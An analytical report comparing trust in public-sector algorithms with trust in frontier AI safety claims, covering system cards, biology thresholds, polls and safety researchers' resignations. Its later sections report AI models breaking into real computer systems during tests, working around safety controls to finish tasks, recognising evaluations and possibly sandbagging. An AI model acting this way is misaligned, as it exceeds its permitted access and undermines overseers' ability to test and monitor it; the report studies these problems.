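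The childcare benefits scandal involved a different system and had a very large number of victims. About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit, and the tax office used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the model's use of nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, people of foreign descent had 8.4 times the odds of being selected by the model in 2014, and 5.7 times in 2018.

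This took years to come out. The data protection authority got a tip in April 2017, but in July the tax office told it that nationality was not a selection criterion. The head of the benefits division corrected that statement only in April 2019. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud and consistently refused to explain its decisions to them. By October 2024 the government had recognised 37,700 parents as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024). Each will get at least €30,000, which adds up to more than €1.1 billion.

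Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal, but the tax office kept using algorithms. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes a dispute over press reports that the regulator considered more than 50 of the tax office's algorithms illegal. The tax office replied that the regulator had only raised doubts. As with American risk scores, the scandal hurt the reputation of algorithms much more than it reduced their use. The model was also only part of the problem, because officials decided to demand the money back and withhold their reasons.

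### England's exam grades

The pandemic forced England to cancel its 2020 exams, including A-levels, which largely determine who gets into which university. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) promised that a grade would mean the same thing at every school and be worth about as much as in other years.

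Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's formula then predicted how many students would get each grade, using the school's past results and adjusting for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams. It assigned those grades in rank order, with the highest going to the top-ranked students. In large classes, the teachers' predicted grades did not count. Small classes gave too little data for a reliable prediction, so their students got grades based partly or wholly on their teachers' predictions.

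If no chemistry student at a school had earned the top grade in recent years, this year's best student would probably not get one either, however good she was. Ofqual knew about this problem. Roger Taylor told Parliament in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that it affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be roughly 1,400 at A-level. Ofqual could not tell in advance which of those grades were wrong, so it relied on appeals to correct them.

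When students got their results on 13 August, 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades, or about 281,000, were lower than their teachers had predicted. Most fell by only one grade, but that could mean losing a university place. Ofqual did have a good reason to lower some of them, because the teachers' predictions would have put 37.7% of grades at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019.

On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula and awarded the teachers' grades instead. The UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* cited "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" as the reason. Camden's *Fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable to public* reports that Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the formula a "mutant algorithm". Taylor's account is more worrying for anyone who designs such systems, because he said that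 the formula had worked as intended and that 89% of consultation respondents had supported its aims beforehand. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had to withdraw similar models.

Many people believed that the formula favoured the rich, but the evidence for this depends on whether its grades are compared with 2019's results or with teachers' grades. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools from 2019 to 2020, but by only 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Private schools often had small classes, where the formula kept more of the teachers' generous grades. But Taylor argued that using teachers' grades everywhere would have given private schools an even bigger relative advantage. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) later found that the calculated grades had not disadvantaged students from poorer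 families.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) concluded that perceived unfairness was a key cause of public anger, even though official analysis had found no widening of the gaps between groups. That analysis did little to reassure students who had lost a grade without sitting an exam. Their objection resembles Loomis's complaint that his score described a group and not him. In January 2021 the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

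### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in July 2015, was supposed to recover overpaid welfare and improve the federal budget. Unlike algorithms that predict behaviour, it averaged a person's income from a longer period over two-week periods and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one.

Averaging income goes wrong whenever income is uneven. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income while claiming benefits, and the government could demand money from them.

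Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or around A$4,000 each. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the next government, led by the rival party, counted more than 500,000 victims and accused its predecessors of ignoring warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers for almost five years.

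The scheme collapsed only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the commission found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the rules for calculating income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also examined the lawyers, appeals tribunal, ombudsman and information commissioner who might have stopped the scheme "but did not or could not".

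Robodebt was a much worse algorithm than England's exam formula, yet it lasted over four years and the formula lasted four days. One likely reason is that students across the country got their results on the same morning, many had articulate parents and teachers supporting them, and universities were about to fill their places. Robodebt's victims each dealt with the government separately, and many people were probably ready to believe the victims had cheated.

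### Credit scores and hurricane forecasts

Credit scoring has lasted for decades despite sharing several features that critics disliked in COMPAS. The formulas behind the main American scores are trade secrets, average scores differ by race, and mistakes in people's files are common. Lenders wanted faster and more consistent decisions than loan officers made. Public complaints led to regulation instead of abolition. American laws from the 1970s let people dispute errors in their files, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and forbid lenders to consider race or sex.

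Lenders also find out whether the people they accept repay their loans, and they lose money if a score is badly wrong. They cannot see whether the people they refused would have repaid, just as courts cannot see what jailed defendants would have done if released. Credit scoring is an imperfect comparison because it is mostly private. Its use also shows only that lenders trust the scores, since a borrower who needs a mortgage can hardly avoid being scored.

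AI hurricane forecasting is much newer. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models operationally in late June 2025 and added Google DeepMind's model to some of its combined forecasts in 2026. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, calls that model one of the best-performing aids for predicting a storm's path and strength. The model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

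When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. The hurricane came ashore there, near Destin, so anyone with a map could see which forecast was right.

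Forecasters still make the decision themselves. Brown warned that individual models can "wildly flip" between one forecast and the next, so specialists decide which ones to believe and how to combine them. They also use live aircraft and satellite data. The DeepMind model is far harder to inspect than the PSA's nine factors, so people can evidently accept a model that is hard to inspect if they have another way to check it.

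### What separates the failures from the survivors

Identifiable victims clearly mattered in the exam, childcare and Robodebt cases. But SyRI was shut down without a proven victim, and credit scoring is still in use even though millions of applicants have been refused.

Systems that offered a right of appeal lost trust anyway. Students could appeal or sit an exam in the autumn, but many would have lost their university places by then. Robodebt's victims could go to a tribunal, but the scheme continued. An appeal probably helps only if it is quick and people can find out what they need to prove. Nobody needs to appeal a hurricane forecast, because it doesn't involve accusing or grading anyone.

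People also keep relying on some algorithms when they have alternatives. Forecasters still have their physics-based models, and banks could go back to loan officers. But having an alternative ready does seem to let people abandon a system faster. England could drop its formula in days because it already had the teachers' grades.

How quickly predictions can be checked against outcomes fits the five cases best. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the actual storm within days, and their decisions don't affect the storm's path. Lenders wait longer but eventually see who repays. Nobody could test the exam grades this way. Ofqual wrote of students who thought they would have done better in an exam, "We will never know." Pretrial scores fall in between, since researchers can follow only the people whom courts release. Claims about catastrophic AI risk have no observed outcomes to check against.

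| Case | Identifiable victims | Appeal | Quick check against outcomes | Ready alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch fraud detection | None proved for SyRI; tens of thousands for childcare benefit | Hard, because people got no explanation | No | Checks without risk profiles |
| English exam grades | Yes, on results day | Yes, but too slow for many | No | Teachers' grades |
| Robodebt | More than 400,000 | Yes, but it did not stop the scheme | Only case by case, from payslips | Checking actual fortnightly pay |
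| Credit scores | Yes, people wrongly refused | Yes, for errors in files | Yes for lenders, within a few years | Loan officers' judgement |
| AI hurricane forecasts | Nobody singled out | None | Yes, within days | Physics-based models |

Five cases can prove very little, especially when their outcomes were known before they were chosen. Spectacular failures are easier to find than algorithms that officials quietly use or drop, which rarely make the news. Only two of the algorithms here have survived, and one has been in official use for less than 18 months. The cases also differ in many ways that the table leaves out, such as who pays for a mistake. A bad credit score can cost the lender money, but Robodebt's errors brought in money for the government that made them. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple rules, such as the idea that an algorithm won't lose trust until someone can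 point to a victim.

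## How closely do AI safety claims resemble the claim of neutrality?

When a developer announces that its newest model can't help anyone invent a biological weapon, the claim isn't proved right or wrong within days, as a hurricane forecast is. Readers have to judge it by the evidence and reasoning behind it, which have a lot in common with the case for neutral risk scores. The main differences are that AI developers often stress the danger themselves, and that outsiders are much less likely to catch a mistake than ProPublica was with COMPAS.

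### Where developers make safety claims

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports how they tested it, what safeguards it has and why they think it is safe enough to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American company released in September, is more than 200 pages long.

The thresholds in a system card come from the developer's safety framework, which lists the capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of the commitments in these frameworks are voluntary, and companies revise them. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Anthropic still promises certain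 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of the company's earlier commitments are now only recommendations for the whole industry.

A safety case is a step-by-step argument that the evidence shows a risk to be acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) works much like one. To argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, the company defends eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and the seventh is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. This format lets critics say exactly which claim they reject, but it doesn't make every claim testable. For example, it is hard to imagine an experiment that would confirm the seventh.

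### The biology threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team working on a new weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

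Nobody can test that directly without developing a weapon, so part of the evidence comes from harmless problems. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. For Mythos 5.2, some teams worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on one about rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a detailed commentary on the system card.

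Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The teams had the equivalent of two working days, so by this estimate the model made them about seven times as fast. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released only seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished in time without the model.

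Other results were more reassuring. No team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and misidentified small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic called these failures of judgement "subtle yet pervasive".

Anthropic inferred from results like these that the model could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist. The inference is plausible, but it assumes that weaknesses on harmless problems would also appear in weapons work, and that a team with months to spend could not work around them. The teams also had operational problems that may have come from the software around the model, so the model may be more capable than the exercise showed.

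The September results leave a lot of room for interpretation. In the crop exercise, graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. That sounds close to what CB-2 describes, at least for ordinary specialists and a harmless task. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, partly because it took real expertise to catch the model's mistakes. A different panel could have been less sure, given the same results.

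Anthropic itself made the decision about Mythos 5.2. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, examined Mythos 5.2 before release, but only for its ability to do AI research.

Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had pushed it over. But he wanted to know what score would have crossed it. He described the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes", though he added that this usually leads to good decisions. He worried most that small improvements would at some point add up to a sudden change, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

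He rejected a different judgement in the same card, that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating research. In September, Anthropic had given two reasons for the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, one of which was that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A few days before the Mythos 5.2 card came out, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because that estimate is so close to 2, the conclusion depends heavily on how strictly one reads "sustained".

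### Stand-ins for what matters

Risk scores predict arrests because nobody has a full record of crime. AI developers have a similar problem, because they want to know how dangerous their systems are in the world but measure how they perform on tests.

A test score can greatly overstate or understate what a model can do. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. This doesn't show that the model is more than twice as good a virologist. On another test, models design pieces of DNA that could assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a passing design would produce a working virus. It also suspects that the grading fails some approaches that would work.

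A low score can also mean that the test gave the model too few resources. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but questioned a test in which the model competed with human experts at designing RNA sequences. It estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so the result may have understated the model's ability.

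The best-known criticism of such stand-ins is *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues. They calculated a general capability score for each of many models and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. More capable models did better on many of these benchmarks, so a company could build a more powerful model and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety.

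The criticism applies less to the biology threshold, where a more capable model looks more dangerous, so nobody could present a higher virology score as good news. The temptation there is to explain why a high score doesn't count, and outsiders have difficulty telling a good explanation from a convenient one.

Developers have become more open about some of these weaknesses. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about whether a model had already seen test questions in training, which would inflate its scores. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic classed a test of the model's ability to run covert influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test no longer seemed hard enough to be informative.

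### Where to draw the line

No experiment can determine how much help with a weapon is "significant", just as Kentucky's court records could not show how many nights in jail are justified to prevent one missed hearing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats the choice of how much risk to accept as part of the planning done before any measurement.

The value judgement is easiest to see in the safeguards. Software that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks harmless ones from students and medical researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce these false alarms. The company kept its blocks on the riskiest subjects, such as virology. Loosening the safeguards is the same kind of choice as raising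 the PSA's cutoff from 4 to 5. Anthropic may have struck the right balance, but the people who would suffer in an attack had no say in it. Local officials choose the PSA's thresholds, and voters can at least remove some of those officials.

The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, on 26 May 2026 so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". In June it announced that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but admitted that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-funded attackers. There is no evidence that the new wording changed the result, and definitions need to improve as people learn more. But when a company changes its own standard shortly before a close decision, it has to rely on the public to assume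 it acted in good faith.

In practice, the threshold matters less than it appears to. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections to Mythos 5 for both kinds of weapon, even though it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. The company treated Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 similarly. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful case, but it means readers can't tell from "not crossed" how worried the company is.

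### Who holds the evidence

Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 in-house. METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a small number of its own tests. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text. Simula notes that some headline results for Mythos 5 came from internal or proprietary methods that outsiders can't reproduce, and that this is common across the industry.

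Northpointe had less control over the evidence than an AI developer does, since ProPublica could count COMPAS's errors from public records. For a claim about biological weapons, outsiders have no public predictions or results to check. Anyone can ask Fable 5.2 questions, but its safeguards block many of the ones that would matter most.

The public therefore learns about some failures only when the company reports them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure from the August report. For eleven months, the software that blocks dangerous biology and chemistry requests was not running on conversations with the company's contractors. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell how many similar problems other developers have found and not disclosed, or have never found.

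AI developers have a better excuse for secrecy than Northpointe had. Publishing every detail of how a model helped to plan an attack might help the next attacker. The Dutch government made a similar argument about SyRI and lost in court. Even a good reason for withholding evidence doesn't make developers' safety claims better supported.

### Makers that warn about their own products

Supporters of risk scores promised more objective decisions, whereas frontier AI developers often describe their products in terms that their harshest critics might use. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reports that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, found it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading quickly for superhuman AI without stronger safety measures across the industry. Anthropic did not make that model generally available.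 According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company said that two of its models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

AI companies sometimes warn that their newer models are more dangerous, whereas it is hard to imagine Northpointe announcing that COMPAS had become more biased. The contrast shouldn't be overstated, since some creators of risk scores also warned about the limits of their tools. Warnings can also benefit a company, because a model described as dangerous in the wrong hands seems powerful, which can attract buyers.

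This candour should make trust less likely to collapse, because people who hear that a risk is "low, but still not negligible" have had some warning. People who hear that a score is neutral may feel deceived by the first clear example of bias. But vague claims are also harder to prove wrong. Researchers can check how often people with Dana's score miss court, while Anthropic's summary gives no percentage for "low", so it is unclear what would count as a mistake.

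### Models that change within months

The PSA has used the same nine factors for years, so a study of Kentucky cases from 2013 and 2014 was still relevant to courts in 2020.

AI models are soon replaced. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A careful two-year study of any of them would probably describe a model that few people still used. Anthropic's comprehensive August risk report covered its models only up to 15 July, so it was already a little out of date when it appeared.

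Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Doing so by testing alone would have required writing harder tasks. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 criticized Anthropic for apparently introducing no new automated test for CB-2 since late May, a period in which the company released several stronger models.

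One advantage of rapid change is that a developer can fix a weakness in the next version, while a county may keep a flawed formula for a decade. But each new model needs its own evidence, because a good record for the last one is only a rough guide.

### What a thousand clean tests can show

A developer can count ordinary failures. But if it sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a model and the safeguards block every one, the true failure rate could still be above zero.

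Let p be the chance that the safeguards fail on any one request. If the requests are independent, the chance of no failures in 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The clean result is therefore good evidence against a rate that high, but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, which would produce a clean result 37% of the time. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

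| Tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bound of 0.3% on a model's failure rate might be fine if a failure means a rude answer, but it would not be very reassuring if people used the model millions of times a day and a single failure could help someone start an epidemic.

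Tests can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. If we count each incident once, that is one per 47,000 transcripts. A run of 1,000 tests would miss a failure that rare about 98% of the time.

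Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. This rate is roughly 2,500 times lower than the first, although the models had behaved no better. The rate fell because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts from situations where such a break-in was much less likely.

The same problem affects any upper bound. The 0.3% applies only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers don't make typical requests. They look for the one way of asking that works, and can then repeat or share it. A thousand typical requests are therefore weak evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand an attacker.

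The biology judgement doesn't even have a count of this kind behind it, because replacing a leading weapons expert isn't a task a model can pass or fail a thousand times. Anthropic relied largely on the opinions of a few specialists. According to the outside review, possibly fewer than ten people did the expert testing of Mythos 5.1. Courts using the PSA eventually find out how many released defendants miss their hearings, but if the biology judgement is wrong, the first recorded outcome could be an attack.

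### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason to doubt that tests resemble use. A scoresheet would give Dana the same 4 whether or not researchers were checking it, but a frontier model might behave well because it recognizes the test.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

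The effect on the upper bound can be severe. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound for those situations rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the clean result provides no evidence about those situations. These figures assume the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. But the developer can't tell from the test scores alone whether recognising the tests changed the model's behaviour.

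Researchers worry that a model will deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, which they call sandbagging. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's biology skills partly on a version with its safety training removed, so that it would not refuse. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, and its monitoring found no sandbagging. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

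The break-ins show that the opposite mistake, taking real systems for simulated ones, can be just as harmful. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error, the systems they attacked were real.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by monitoring models at work. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety controls to finish a task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. This is the closest thing the industry has to Kentucky's court records, because it shows what a model did in real use. But monitoring can miss behaviour, and it finds problems only after the model is in use.

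## Has trust in AI safety claims already fallen?

A company's internal monitoring results persuade only readers who believe the company. Polls and resignations in 2026 suggest that many people don't, but these reflect different kinds of trust. Someone who dislikes AI can still accept that a particular model won't help anyone build a weapon, and an engineer can think the company is heading for disaster while standing by every figure in its system card. Plenty of evidence shows how Americans feel about AI, and some shows how far they trust the companies that make it, but pollsters don't seem to have asked them about any specific safety claim.

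### How Americans feel about AI

In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Another 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew surveyed 3,488 people.

According to its published questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel, and offered those three answers. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, first explaining that AI programs learn tasks that humans typically do. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

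| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the rise happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Both surveys used the same wording, so the change of question can't explain it. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the December survey, and many Americans probably became warier as they heard about chatbots or tried one.

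Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023, but it has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and risen by 13 points among adults under 30.

Even in 2021, only 18% of adults were more excited than concerned, so this series has no early period of enthusiasm. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

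All of this is weak evidence about trust in AI safety claims. In the June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but someone worried about being replaced at work may have no opinion on whether Claude has crossed a biology threshold.

### Trust in the companies

Pew also asked how confident people were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence, the same share as in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

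Over two years, distrust fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The resulting 12-point gap is modest by American standards, but it is worth watching because König and Wenzelburger found, in their study of risk scores, that tools ran into trouble once they became a political issue.

A more recent poll was worse for the industry. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies: 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all. Another 21% had some trust, and only 3% had a lot.

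The two polls asked different questions, so the 15-point gap between them does not measure a rise in distrust since February. Quinnipiac asked about leaders and Pew about companies, and people may well think worse of a famous chief executive than of the firm. The polls also offered different answer choices.

Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, on whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. Between the two polls, AI models from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction. If those events changed public opinion, the change did not show up in the answers to this question.

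The Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closest to measuring views of safety claims. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. This worry concerns the companies' overall effort, and a person could share it without doubting any published test result. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. That was up from 36% a month earlier, but a three-point change between two polls could easily be noise.

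To show that trust has collapsed, we would need survey data in which trust starts high. The best candidate is an annual survey by Edelman, a public relations firm. In 2024 it reported that 35% of Americans trusted AI companies, down from 50% five years earlier. That is a real fall, but 50% isn't very high, and few people could have named an AI company in 2019. The fall also happened before most developers had published a safety framework, so broken safety promises can hardly have caused it.

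### People keep using the products

Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of American adults now use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question slightly. ChatGPT use rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT has passed a billion monthly users worldwide, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*.

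Growing use of chatbots is weak evidence that people believe AI safety claims. Courts kept using risk scores after many reformers turned against them, but the cases are only partly comparable because most chatbot users choose to use the technology, while defendants don't choose to be scored. Even so, users may trust a chatbot to summarise an email without considering whether the next model could help a terrorist. Catastrophic risks also fall on everybody, so a worried person would gain very little protection by giving up ChatGPT.

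It may also help explain why Americans in another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### The resignations

The people who run the tests are best placed to judge a safety claim, and some of them have been complaining in public for years. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act according to human goals and values. He resigned in May 2024, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI disbanded his team the same month. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, left that October, and the company broke up his team too, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

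Anthropic mostly escaped this kind of criticism until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

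According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not accuse either company of faking that work.

The replies from colleagues who stayed were more surprising than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

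These statements don't contradict Anthropic's system cards, because Hubinger was talking about models that don't exist yet. Someone can consistently believe that Mythos 5.2 can't replace a leading weapons specialist and that some later model will kill everyone. But people who hear both claims from the same company may reasonably wonder how much to trust its assurance about the current model.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October bears more directly on safety claims, because he helped write them. He worked on the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that advanced AI needed safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits,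 says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Robinson's essay, reports his argument that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as systems get more powerful. This is a good argument against relying on the method for catastrophic risks, where the first failure may be the catastrophe. It is weaker for ordinary faults, which developers often can't find any other way.

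OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't "become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. This reply is another safety claim that outsiders have no way to check.

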